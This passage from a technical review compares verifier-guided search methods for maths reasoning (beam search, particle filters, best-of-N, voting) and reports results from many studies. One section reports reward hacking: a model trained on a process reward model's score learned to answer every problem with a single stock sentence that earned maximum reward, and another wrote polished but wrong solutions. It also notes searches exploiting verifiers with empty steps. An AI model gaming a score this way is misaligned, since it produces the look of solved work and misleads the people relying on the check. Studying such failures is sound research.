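The same limit applies when a verifier checks whole solutions. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had models write at least 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a set of short coding problems. They used the benchmark's unit tests as the verifier, then ran the programs that passed on a much larger set of hidden tests. Weaker models' passing programs failed the hidden tests more often. For several models, even unlimited tries could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, a strong model at the time.

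They also found that the share of wrong programs among the accepted ones rose with the number of tries. Each task's ceiling stays fixed, but easy tasks pass early, so later acceptances come mostly from hard tasks, which have lower ceilings. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models in that comparison. In the hard-step example, accepting a step has a negative expected value even if the penalty for a wrong step only equals the reward for a right one.

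### Why the highest score can be worse than a passing one

When a model redraws a step until the verifier accepts it, accuracy eventually levels off. Keeping the highest-scoring candidate from a large pool can do worse, because accuracy may rise at first and then fall as the pool grows.

Suppose half of a generator's steps are right and score 0.8, and 49% are wrong and score 0.3. The remaining 1% are empty remarks that score 0.95 but don't advance the solution. The highest-scoring of n candidates is right if at least one candidate is right and none are empty. The probability of this is $0.99^n-0.49^n$.

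| Candidates | Top-scoring step is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 74% |
| 6 | 93% |
| 32 | 72% |
| 128 | 28% |

A system that redraws until a step scores above 0.5 would be right 98% of the time. Steps scoring 0.8 and 0.95 both pass, so the empty remarks are as rare among accepted steps as in the generator's output. Ranking steps by score puts an empty remark first whenever one appears, which is more likely in a larger pool.

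Random noise in the scores can have a similar effect. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, consider one right candidate among n − 1 wrong ones. The right one is better by Δ, and the scorer adds noise with standard deviation σ to every score. The best of many noisy scores is usually an overestimate, which gives the top wrong candidate a bonus of about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}$. This bonus cancels the right candidate's advantage at a pool size of

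$$\hat n = 1+\exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

or about 8 candidates if Δ is twice σ, and 91 if it is three times σ.

This limit is cautious because it assumes that the pool contains at most one right candidate. If the share of right candidates stays constant and the scores of right and wrong candidates have the same normally distributed noise, a larger pool makes the winner more likely to be right. Accuracy falls when the very highest scores go mostly to wrong steps, as in the example with the empty remarks.

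Dalal and colleagues tested beam search on 5,975 questions from MR-Ben with three small generators. At width k, the search kept k prefixes and drew k continuations of each. They first scored solutions by perplexity, a measure of how predictable the text is under the generator. Going from a single solution to width 4 lowered accuracy by 5.4 points with Llama and 3.9 with Mistral, and left it unchanged with Qwen. With a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd labels, the same change raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points. Even this fairly weak PRM therefore improved accuracy when selecting from 16 candidates, the largest pool they tried.

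*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested larger pools of candidate steps, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen generator and process reward model (PRM). Averaged over 23 sets of maths problems, keeping the highest-scoring of 20 candidates at each step solved 71.2% of problems, compared with 71.6% when choosing from six. The generator was capable of better results, since at least one of eight independent solutions had the right answer for 79.8% of problems. The PRM's scores were also least informative early in a solution, where selection matters most. Their correlation with a correct final answer was about 0.5 near the end and 0.37 ten steps earlier.

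### Guided search falls behind as samples increase

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) provides the most detailed measurements. It tested two 7-billion-parameter generators, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on GSM8K and MATH500. The verifiers were a value model trained on final answers and a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's step labels.

Their beam search kept b prefixes, drew eight continuations for each, and returned b finished solutions. They compared its coverage with that of b independently written solutions. This comparison favours the search because it leaves out the steps the search discarded. To return 32 solutions, the search drew 256 candidates at every step.

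With one solution, guided search was ahead. On GSM8K, guided search with the PRM led by more than 20 points, but repeated sampling had overtaken it at 16 solutions. At 32, repeated sampling led guided search by about 5 points with the PRM and about 10 with the value model. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook guided search with the value model at only four solutions. The table breaks down the MATH results for DeepSeekMath by difficulty, with Level 5 the hardest. Differences are in percentage points, and positive numbers mean that guided search had higher coverage.

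| Difficulty | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, held out | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, held out | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

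With the PRM on Level 5 problems, guided search went from 2.5 points ahead to 37.8 behind. For the last two rows, Yu and colleagues left the tested level out of training. This increased the value model's deficit at 32 solutions by 6.5 points on Level 4 and 8.9 on Level 5, but increased the PRM's deficit by only 2.3 and 1.3. The generator hadn't trained on those levels either, so the verifier may not explain the whole change.

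To find out why searches failed, they completed each candidate prefix several times (4 for GSM8K and 16 for MATH) and called it usable if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of failed searches with the value model, the search had usable prefixes at some step and discarded all of them. In the rest, the generator failed to produce a usable prefix. The test for usability is as lenient as completion-based step labels, so some discarded prefixes may have contained errors. Selection failed most often when few candidates were usable.

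When a search loses variety, it can return 32 solutions and still miss the right answer. If a generator solves a problem 10% of the time, 32 independent attempts have a 97% chance of including a right answer. In a beam search, however, all 32 solutions may descend from the same early step. If that step is wrong and the generator never recovers, all 32 fail. So if the surviving first step is sound only 40% of the time, coverage is at most 40%, however many solutions the search returns.

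Coverage counts a problem as solved if even one of 32 solutions is right, though a user without an answer key may never find that solution. In the tests by Cinquin and colleagues, eight solutions per problem included a right one for 79.8% of problems, but the best PRM-based choice among them was right for 72.7%. A 37.8-point deficit in coverage therefore doesn't mean that the final answers were 37.8 points less accurate.

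This difference may help explain an apparent conflict with earlier work. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) measured the accuracy of a single answer, chosen by a score-weighted vote, using one of Google's PaLM 2 models. Beam search beat best-of-N on fairly hard problems but got worse on easy ones as the budget grew. On a hard problem, one right solution among many wrong ones raises coverage but seldom wins a vote. A search that produces more right solutions on some problems can therefore improve accuracy while lowering coverage.

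### Wrong steps that score well

Snell and colleagues also found that the search selected some solutions that ended in repetitive steps that added little information, and others that were only one or two steps long. They attributed the shrinking returns from search to this exploitation of the PRM. A search that looked several steps ahead before choosing generally did worst for the same budget, partly because looking ahead used computation.

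A PRM trained to detect errors can give high scores to steps that restate the problem or list its conditions, because these steps are correct even though they bring the answer no closer. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from MATH. The paper's beam search kept five prefixes, drew five continuations of each, and scored them with a Qwen PRM trained on mathematics. It solved 77.4% of MATH problems, compared with 70.6% for a single unguided solution. On the science questions in ScienceQA, it solved only 44.8%, compared with 56.0% for a single unguided solution.

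The next experiment varied the number of prefixes and candidates together from one to eight, on 100 problems from each of three benchmarks. Beam search stayed competitive on MATH. With the step scores, accuracy began to fall at about five prefixes on OlympiadBench and three on ScienceQA, so extra computation started to reduce accuracy sooner outside the subject the verifier was trained on.

Training a generator to maximise PRM scores selects for high scores much more strongly than search does. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on AIME problems with the score of Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM as its only reward. The model soon answered every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step.", which earned the maximum reward without solving any of them. Search can't change the generator this way, but it will pick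 such a sentence over a real solution step whenever the generator produces it and the PRM scores it higher.

Training against a different PRM, Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter model, produced long, elaborate solutions that were mostly wrong. Rewards rose above 0.8 while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. To measure how much of the gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had another model reword the solutions without changing the mathematics. On problems from a different year, training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and the rewording cut it to 0.472, so wording alone accounted for about 43% of the gain.

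They also showed the Qwen PRM solutions without the problem statement, and its score fell by just 0.07 on average. A verifier that barely uses the problem is unlikely to detect that a solution has misread four batches of two dozen cookies as four dozen cookies.

### Random selection and flatter weights

If the top scores are unreliable, a system can follow them less closely. When choosing 8 of 64 candidates, Yu and colleagues sampled from a softmax over the value model's scores instead of taking the eight highest-scoring candidates. They measured how much more often the chosen eight included a usable prefix.

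| Change to the selection rule | GSM8K | MATH | Level 4, held out | Level 5, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, temperature 0.1 | +1.6 | +2.8 | +8.7 | +5.3 |
| Lottery, temperature 1 | +2.0 | +5.4 | +11.8 | +10.3 |
| Lottery, temperature 10 | +1.6 | +6.1 | +11.2 | +11.2 |
| Score one full completion of each candidate | +1.8 | +1.7 | +6.0 | +2.5 |

At temperature 10, a candidate scoring 1 is only about 1.1 times as likely to be drawn as one scoring 0, so the choice is almost random. It still beat the ranking everywhere, which is a poor result for the verifier. But varied selections do better on this measure because it requires only one usable prefix among eight. If 10% of candidates are usable, eight random picks include at least one usable candidate 57% of the time, even though most of the picks are unusable. Yu and colleagues tested the new rules on individual selections, not in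 complete searches, so the gains may not carry over to final accuracy.

In the last row, the generator finishes each candidate once, and the same verifier scores the finished solution instead of the prefix. This also helped, but it requires 64 completions at every selection.

Particle filters already select by lottery, but they lose variety when a few prefixes receive most of the weight. Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, found that overconfident PRM scores cause this early in a solution, when there is little evidence about which prefix will succeed. Their method flattens the weights when the effective sample size falls to half the number of particles or less. It divides the scores by a temperature of

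$$\frac{N}{\text{ESS}}\left(1-\frac{t}{T}\right)$$

before applying softmax, where ESS is the effective sample size, t is the current step and T is the maximum number of steps. For example, if ESS is a quarter of N and the search is a quarter of the way through, the temperature is 3. A prefix with eight times the weight of another then has only twice the weight. The method operates only in the first half of the search, so that scores count fully once they have become more informative.

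Flattening raised accuracy in some settings but not others. On 128 MATH500 problems, it raised accuracy from 60.2% to 66.4% (eight more problems solved) with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen generator, and from 70.3% to 71.1% with a 7-billion-parameter one. On GSM8K, it made no difference with the smaller generator and lowered accuracy slightly with the larger. On AIME 2025 with Qwen3-1.7B, it raised accuracy from 26.6% to 38.9% when solutions were limited to 12,000 tokens, but lowered it from 20.0% to 18.9% when they were limited to 4,000. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three percentage points.

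Giannone and colleagues also tried weighting each particle by the score of a trial next step. This added another 0.6 to 2.2 points on AIME, averaged over several budgets, but required generating one extra step per particle each time. They acknowledge that flattening the weights helps less as the number of particles grows, and that it can't correct a PRM that is consistently wrong. Flatter weights keep a sound prefix among the particles for longer, but it still needs good scores at later steps to remain there.

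### Voting among guided solutions

Voting limits how much one overrated solution can affect the answer. Fadeeva and colleagues tested a step-scored beam search on five benchmarks in maths, science, common sense and logic. Returning the search's top-scoring solution gave an average accuracy of 46.0%, below the 47.9% for a single unguided solution. Taking a majority vote among the same search's five finished solutions raised the average to 57.0%.

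Their own method also chooses steps randomly. It accepts a proposed step with probability $(V\hat Q)^\alpha$, where V is the PRM's score for correctness and $\hat Q$ is a second verifier's estimate of the chance of finishing correctly. With α = 10, a step with a combined score of 0.9 is accepted 35% of the time and one with 0.8 is accepted 11% of the time. After five rejections, the system randomly picks one of the rejected steps, favouring those with high scores. It generates five independent solutions this way and returns the most common answer.

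This method reached 63.1%, or 61.8% with the PRM's score alone. Most of the gain over voting among beams therefore came from random acceptance and independent solutions, and less from the second verifier. The 63.1% is the best result from four settings of α, but the worst, 59.5%, still beat the 57.0% from voting among step-scored beams. Majority voting among 25 unguided solutions averaged 56.2%, so voting itself accounts for much of the recovery from 46.0%.

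Voting works when wrong solutions disagree with one another. If the verifier steers most solutions to the same wrong answer, that answer wins the vote. Fadeeva and colleagues tested robustness by adding random noise to the verifier's scores, and their method held up comparatively well. But independent noise tends to scatter the errors, so the test is weaker evidence of how the method would perform with a verifier that makes the same mistake in every solution.

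### Checking the final answer exactly

An exact check of the finished solution removes the limit that verifier errors place on repeated attempts. A proof checker, for example, never accepts an invalid proof, so the system can keep trying until a proof passes. Stroebl and colleagues treat proof checkers as exact, unlike unit tests, which can pass a program with a bug that no test covers.

A step verifier can then miss errors without making the final result wrong, and its main use is to save work. In the hard-step example, the generator needs 10 complete attempts on average without a step verifier. With one, it still writes the hard step about 11 times, but it continues the solution after only three of those tries. This saves a lot of work if the rest of the solution is long, but none if the hard step comes last.

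But an exact check can accept only solutions that the search produces, so accuracy equals coverage. The coverage deficits that Yu and colleagues measured at 32 solutions would then mean fewer solved problems. A system with an exact checker therefore has good reason to generate some solutions from scratch without step selection, in case the verifier has discarded every usable prefix.

Most maths problems have no such checker, and comparing a final number with an answer key leaves the reasoning unchecked. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic grading of final answers with manual grading of whole solutions. Some solutions reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Drawing more samples didn't eliminate these false positives, whether the system selected whole solutions or individual steps. They were more common on harder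 problems, as in ProcessBench.

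## Measured gains over reranking finished solutions

Coverage measures which problems a search could solve, but a user usually wants one answer for a given amount of computation. With equal computation and the same verifier, the best searches answer two or three percentage points more problems correctly than best-of-N when the generator is already fairly good at the problems. Reported gains are much larger with weak generators, up to 15 points in one test. Plain beam search improves less on best-of-N, and sometimes doesn't improve on it at all.

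### What a fair comparison has to count

If best-of-N ranks finished solutions with the same PRM that the search uses to score steps, any difference in accuracy comes from steering. If best-of-N uses an ORM instead, the difference also reflects the change of verifier. The way each method picks its final answer also affects accuracy. In tests by Fadeeva and colleagues, choosing the answer by majority vote instead of taking the top-scoring solution raised the average accuracy of the same beam search by 11 points, more than most searches gain over best-of-N.

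Search and reranking should also write the same number of tokens, including the steps that the search discards. This count still omits the verifier's work. A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. Suppose a solution has ten steps of 60 tokens, and the generator and verifier each have 7 billion parameters. Best-of-32 writes 19,200 tokens and the verifier reads them once, so checking takes about as much arithmetic as writing.

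A search that writes 32 steps per round needs scores ten times. If the verifier stores its calculations between rounds, it still reads only 19,200 tokens. If it starts from the beginning each time, it reads

$$32\times60\times(1+2+\dots+10)=105{,}600$$

tokens, or 5.5 times as many. Reading is faster than writing because a model can process many tokens at once, so the extra time is smaller than this suggests. But the search has to wait for the verifier ten times and best-of-N only once. A search that returns to old prefixes also has to recompute the generator's cache for them.

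An average over a benchmark can also hide a gain on hard problems and a loss on easy ones. A search has more settings than best-of-N, so choosing them on the test problems inflates its result.

### The same verifier with fewer tokens

Tran and colleagues ran the cleanest of these comparisons, using Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM for every method that needs a verifier. Most methods returned the finished solution that the PRM scored highest. The table gives their results with Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over MATH500, AMC23, AIME24 and Minerva Math (a set of science and maths problems). N is the number of solutions written or, for methods that work in rounds, the number of new prefixes per round.

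| Method | N | Average accuracy | AIME24 only | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single solution | 1 | 44.1% | 11.3% | 800 |
| Majority vote | 32 | 50.2% | 16.7% | 24,900 |
| Best-of-N | 32 | 52.6% | 20.7% | 24,900 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 32 | 47.4% | 16.7% | 28,300 |
| DVTS | 32 | 51.4% | 16.7% | 32,000 |
| Particle filter | 32 | 51.9% | 18.7% | 30,400 |
| Beam search | 32 | 52.1% | 20.0% | 35,300 |
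| Power Backtrack SMC | 8 | 53.8% | 19.3% | 17,300 |
| Subpool Selection | 8 | 54.7% | 20.0% | 16,300 |

All four older search methods scored below best-of-32 and used more tokens. Only Power Backtrack SMC and Subpool Selection beat it, and they used about a third fewer tokens. Returning to old prefixes isn't enough by itself, since Monte Carlo tree search can also do this and had the lowest accuracy of the search methods.

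Subpool Selection's 2.0-point lead over best-of-N varied by benchmark. It led by 4.8 points on Minerva Math, 2.5 on AMC23 (one problem out of 40) and 1.5 on MATH500. On AIME24 it trailed by 0.7 points, but with 30 problems that is only about a fifth of a problem per run.

The average lead was similar with the other two generators. It was 2.5 points with 38% fewer tokens on Qwen2.5-3B, and 2.6 points with 48% fewer tokens on Phi-4-mini. Beam search tied with best-of-32 on Qwen2.5-3B but used 51% more tokens, and it beat best-of-32 by 1.6 points on Phi-4-mini but used 37% more tokens.

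The token savings look more secure than the accuracy gain. When Tran and colleagues fixed the share of the pool that Subpool Selection draws, it scored between 86.0% and 88.0% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, depending on the share, while best-of-32 scored 86.4%. With its default rule, Subpool Selection used 9,100 tokens on that benchmark, compared with 18,800 for best-of-32.

Three further pairs of results show how much comes from returning to old prefixes and how much from the way the search picks them.

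| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add old prefixes to a particle filter | 49.1% | 52.3% | 13,600 | 17,600 |
| Add old prefixes to a particle filter with powered scores | 51.1% | 53.8% | 17,400 | 17,300 |
| Rank a random part of the pool instead of all of it | 51.6% | 54.7% | 18,500 | 16,300 |

The first pair isn't a fair test, because the version with old prefixes used 29% more tokens. The second pair, the matched experiment mentioned earlier, is the best evidence that backtracking itself helps. In the third pair, both versions keep old prefixes. The one that ranks the whole pool can't use them and scored a point below best-of-32, while the random version gained three points with 12% fewer tokens.

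At least one of 32 independent solutions was right on 67.0% of problems. Best-of-32 scores about 14 points lower because it sometimes chooses a wrong solution when a right one is available. The best search scores two points higher than best-of-32. A search can find solutions that are not among those 32, so 67.0% isn't a strict limit. Still, a verifier that ranked finished solutions better could improve accuracy far more than this kind of steering has so far.

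These token counts exclude what the verifier reads and what the generator reprocesses, but the measured running times include both. On MATH500, the two backtracking methods with N = 8 ran about 2.5 times as fast as beam search with N = 32. Best-of-32 and majority voting were the slowest, which Tran and colleagues attribute to sequential generation without pruning. Independent solutions are easy to generate in parallel, so this ranking may not hold on other hardware.

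### Larger gains with weaker generators

Puri and colleagues reported much larger gains for their particle filter. They gave each method 64 generations per problem and used the same Qwen PRM throughout.

| MATH500 accuracy | Single solution | Best-of-64 | Weighted vote | DVTS | Particle filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.8% | 46.6% | 47.8% | 52.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.9% | 58.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% | 74.4% |
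| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 70.0% | 82.6% | 82.8% | 83.4% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.6% | 83.0% | 84.6% | 85.4% | 87.0% |

The particle filter beat the weighted vote by 12 and 15 points with the two general-purpose Llama models, but by only about 2.5 points with the two models specialised in maths. On AIME 2024, it led by one to three problems out of 30. The budget counts generations but not the verifier's extra work during the search.

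The 15-point gain may be partly due to a weak baseline. Choosing the best of 64 solutions raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by only 8.7 points. In Tran and colleagues' tests, choosing the best of 32 with the same PRM raised Phi-4-mini's score by 18 points on the same benchmark. They also compared Puri and colleagues' particle filter with best-of-32 on MATH500. Across their three generators, the filter scored 0.1 to 0.6 points higher but used 24% to 52% more tokens.

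Another test does support a large gain for a very weak generator. Qu (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure*, used Llama-3.2-1B on 500 MATH problems, with the same PRM for all methods. Beam search solved 51.8%, compared with 42.4% for best-of-64. This may be because a weak generator seldom completes a solution without an error, which leaves best-of-N few correct solutions to choose from. A search can remove errors before later steps build on them.

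### When the verifier changes as well

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) compared a new kind of step verifier with an ordinary ORM. They argue that a search should reward progress as well as a high chance of success. Suppose a beam search keeps two prefixes at a time and values each by its chance of success. From a prefix with a value of 0.60, the generator writes steps that lead to values of 0.70, 0.55 and 0.50. From a prefix with a value of 0.30, it writes steps that lead to 0.50, 0.35 and 0.25. Ranking by value keeps the steps that lead to 0.70 and 0.55, although the second lowered the chance of success from 0.60. It drops the step that raised the chance from 0.30 to 0.50.

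Their *process advantage verifier* (PAV) predicts how much a step changes the chance of success for another model, called the *prover*. The search multiplies this change by a constant and adds it to the generator's own estimated chance of success. A very strong or very weak prover doesn't help, because a step hardly changes its chance of success: the strong one can solve the problem even after a useless step, and the weak one fails whatever the step. For the smallest generator, they first built provers by giving the generator several attempts per problem and a verifier to choose among them. Four attempts worked best, but a prover built the same way from the next larger model worked better still.

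With Gemma 2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters fine-tuned on MATH, beam search with the PAV was 10, 10 and 8 points more accurate, respectively, than best-of-N with an ORM. The size of the reduction in computation is unclear. The paper's abstract reports a factor of 1.5 to 5, but its results section reports 5 to 10 after accounting for the three candidate steps that the search generates from each prefix.

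Steering accounts for only part of the gain. When Setlur and colleagues used the PAV only to rank 128 finished solutions from the 9-billion-parameter model, accuracy was already about 4 points higher than with the ORM, so steering contributed roughly 6 of the 10 points. That is still more than in Tran and colleagues' tests, possibly because Setlur and colleagues trained their verifiers for the particular generators they were steering.

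### Easy problems, hard problems and very hard ones

In 2024 tests, Snell and colleagues found that beam search helped on fairly hard problems but not on easy ones, so they proposed choosing the method and amount of computation to suit each problem. According to *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (2026), this could beat a model 14 times larger while using a quarter of the extra computation that best-of-N needs.

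Estimating a problem's difficulty also takes computation. Qu follows a similar protocol and estimates difficulty from 64 solutions to each problem, as many as best-of-64 generates. A comparison that leaves out this computation favours the adaptive method, unless the system can estimate difficulty with less of it.

Later results are similar, though they are weak evidence. *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi, 2026) reports MATH500 results by difficulty. With a budget of 32, beam search solved 63.1% of hard problems and best-of-N solved 55.4%, while on easy problems beam search solved 87.4% and best-of-N solved 89.7%. But beam search used a PRM trained with Math-Shepherd labels, and best-of-N used a different reward model. The paper also states that the PRM performs better at both difficulty levels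 when the budget is large, which is inconsistent with its own figures.

The advantage seems to disappear again on problems that are too hard for the generator. Qu found that accuracy on the hardest fifth of MATH depended on whether the generator could propose a correct step at all, since a verifier can only select from the steps the generator proposes. That may also help explain the tie on AIME24 in Tran and colleagues' tests, where 32 independent solutions included a correct one for only 31% of problems.

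### Checking less often

If most scores barely change from one step to the next, a search can save work by skipping some checks. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, found that over half of the differences between scores two steps apart were below 1% of the score range. Their search keeps a number of prefixes, extends each by g − 1 steps without checking, and then draws B candidates for the next step and scores them. For each step of progress, a kept prefix therefore needs

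$$\frac{g-1+B}{g}\ \text{written steps}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{B}{g}\ \text{verifier calls}.$$

With four candidates, checking every step requires writing four steps and making four verifier calls for each step of the solution. Checking every second step reduces this to 2.5 written steps and two calls, and checking every fourth step reduces it to 1.75 written steps and one call. When g, the number of steps between checks, is 1, the method is ordinary beam search. Chen and colleagues treat it as best-of-N when g equals the number of steps in the whole solution.

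The experiments used MATH500, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the generator and a 1.5-billion-parameter process reward model. For each difficulty level and budget, the adaptive method in the table uses the interval that worked best on 250 separate problems.

| Number of generations | Best-of-N | Beam search | DVTS | Adaptive interval | Adaptive method's computation, relative to best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
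| 64 | 87.6% | 87.0% | 89.2% | 90.1% | 51% |
| 128 | 87.4% | 89.3% | 89.7% | 90.1% | 51% |
| 256 | 87.2% | 88.8% | 89.5% | 90.4% | 59% |

The largest gain over best-of-N is 3.2 points. The abstract's figure of 3.6 comes from choosing the interval on the test problems. Beam search and DVTS used almost the same computation as best-of-N, so DVTS alone gained about two points. The adaptive method also relies on MATH's difficulty labels, which a system in ordinary use wouldn't have.

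The best interval between checks depended on the generator. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did best with a check every third step, while the weaker Llama-3.2-3B needed one after every step on MATH500. Within MATH500, harder problems needed more frequent checks. On the even harder AIME problems, however, less frequent checks tended to work better once the compute budget was moderate or large. Chen and colleagues suggest that these problems benefit from broader exploration, or that the PRM's step scores are less reliable on them. Given enough computation, a larger verifier used every second step reached higher accuracy than a small one used after every step.

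Their accounting understates the compute that frequent checking uses. It counts each verifier call as processing a single token, because the verifier outputs a single score. But the verifier must also read the new step, which may be dozens of tokens long. With a realistic count, checking less often would save more compute than the table shows, and beam search would look worse relative to best-of-N. Their timings show verification taking up a growing share of the waiting time.

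### Choosing which steps to check

Qu tried to reduce verifier calls by filtering candidate steps first. The generator has to write each step as an operation with arguments, so simple rules can reject a step that uses an undefined symbol or contradicts a known constraint. A small learned model ranks the remaining candidates. The verifier then checks only the top few, and the number depends on how spread out the ranking scores are.

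| Version | Verifier calls per problem | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Check every candidate | 64.0 | 45.0% |
| Reject invalid steps by rule | 58.0 | 47.6% |
| Also rank by estimated distance to the goal | 54.0 | 51.8% |
| Full method | 44.8 | 55.2% |

The full method was 3.4 points more accurate than beam search and 12.8 points more accurate than best-of-64, both of which made 64 calls. It made 30% fewer calls than either, although the figure in the abstract is 44%.

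Verifier calls are an uneven measure of compute because best-of-64 uses one call to score a whole solution, while the selective method uses one to judge a single step. The count also leaves out the rules, the ranking model and the training of that model on thousands of steps that the verifier has already judged. The result is most relevant when each verifier call takes a lot of compute, for example if the verifier writes out its reasoning or runs a program. For an ordinary PRM that reads a short step and returns a number, generating steps may take more compute than checking them.

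Best-of-64 also scored lower than a simple majority vote in these tests (42.4% vs. 44.6%). The verifier was evidently poor at ranking finished solutions, so the 12.8-point gap over best-of-64 is partly due to best-of-64 being a weak way to use the verifier.

### Models trained to backtrack

A related experiment removes verifier error. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) trained small models to search within their own text, backtracking without an outside verifier, and compared them with models that write independent solutions. For the independent solutions, they counted a puzzle as solved if any attempt was right, which is reasonable in these games because a program can easily check the result.

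One game was CountDown, a version of the Game of 24 with a variable target. The other was Sudoku, with only about 20 of the 81 cells filled in. For each game, they trained one model on the record of a search program that tries a move, follows it to the end and backs up after a failure. They trained a second model only on correct solutions. The models had only 17 million parameters for CountDown and 38 million for Sudoku.

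With equal computation on 200 new puzzles, the backtracking model did better than independent attempts at Sudoku but worse at CountDown. Solution length is one likely reason. A CountDown solution with four numbers takes three operations, so starting again wastes little work. A hard Sudoku has about 60 empty cells, and an independent attempt has to fill every one correctly. This matches the arithmetic for ten-step and fifty-step solutions, where the benefit of backtracking grew quickly with length.

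The quality of the example searches also mattered. The search program solved 98% of the Sudoku puzzles used for training but only 57% of the CountDown ones, and the backtracking model tended to copy its mistakes. The CountDown model trained on correct solutions usually needed fewer than ten attempts, whereas the search program visited many more dead ends. When Qin and colleagues shortened the example searches by leaving out one intermediate step, the backtracking model caught up with the model trained on correct solutions.

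Backtracking in one long text also adds computation that a token count doesn't measure. The model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so this part of the computation grows with the square of the length. Several short attempts therefore need less arithmetic than one long attempt with the same total number of tokens. A system that deletes rejected steps avoids most of this growth.

Further training by trial and error improved the backtracking models at every budget. It made the models trained on correct solutions more accurate on their first attempt, but they gained less from repeated attempts. A result measured before such training may therefore not hold afterwards.

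### Reasoning models that already correct themselves

A reasoning model can notice and fix some of its own errors, which might leave less for an outside verifier to do. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with small models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its R1 reasoning model. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter value model on 2.5 million pieces of reasoning. The value model learned from whether each completed solution was right, wrong or unfinished, so nobody had to divide the text into steps or label them.

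The search writes blocks of 4,096 tokens, draws two continuations of each prefix, and keeps the higher-scoring half of the blocks. At the end, it takes a weighted vote. The table compares this with a weighted vote among 256 independent solutions, using the same scorer in each row. The 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model generates the solutions, and the figures are averages over four recent American maths competitions.

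| Scorer | Vote among independent solutions | Search, then vote | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their value model | 43.2% | 45.7% | 2.5 |
| Reward model trained on pairs from the same data | 40.6% | 42.3% | 1.7 |
| Qwen PRM, 7 billion parameters | 39.8% | 40.2% | 0.4 |
| Math-Shepherd PRM, 7 billion parameters | 41.2% | 41.6% | 0.4 |

A majority vote without a scorer reached 39.7%. Steering therefore still helps these models, but the gain is modest and depends on a verifier trained on this kind of text. Existing step PRMs added almost nothing, which Wang, Zhou and colleagues attribute to the unfamiliar style of the long reasoning. The 2.5-point gain is also uncertain, because the two results varied by about 1.0 and 1.4 points between repeated runs or resamples.

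The benefit also depended on the final vote. When the search instead returned its top-scoring solution, Wang, Zhou and colleagues didn't see the same improvement over best-of-N. The value model's choices during the search helped too, since a control that picked blocks at random but kept the same final vote did worse than the guided search.

The search is also much coarser than the step-by-step methods. Its solutions averaged 11,219 tokens, or fewer than three blocks, so the verifier made only two or three decisions per solution. Smaller blocks gave worse results. One reason may be that a long block lets the model correct its own mistakes before the verifier judges it, though the experiment didn't test this.

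Some of the gain may come from avoiding solutions that never end. On some benchmarks, up to half of the generator's ordinary solutions hit the length limit before finishing. The value model had learned to predict this failure, and the search cut the average length by 12%. A verifier can therefore help a reasoning model by steering it away from unproductive loops, even if it can't identify a specific wrong step.

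Wang, Zhou and colleagues estimate that the value model adds far less than 1% to the compute used for generation, because the search uses its scores only at the end of each block. This estimate appears to exclude the compute needed to read the block. A 1.5-billion-parameter verifier needs about as much arithmetic to read a text as a generator of the same size needs to write it, although the verifier finishes sooner. The extra compute is relatively small only when the generator is much larger than the verifier.

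They also used the same value model to guide larger DeepSeek models and compared the search with a plain majority vote. The search led by 5.9 points with the 7-billion-parameter model (56.4% to 50.5%) and by 1.4 points with the 14-billion-parameter one (61.0% to 59.6%). These figures don't isolate the effect of steering, because the plain vote used no verifier. With the larger model, the search was 6.1 points ahead on AIME 2024 but 7.4 points behind on AIME 2025. Wang, Zhou and colleagues suggest that the larger model's reasoning may differ too much from the text the value model was trained on, and recommend training a new value model for each more capable generation of models.

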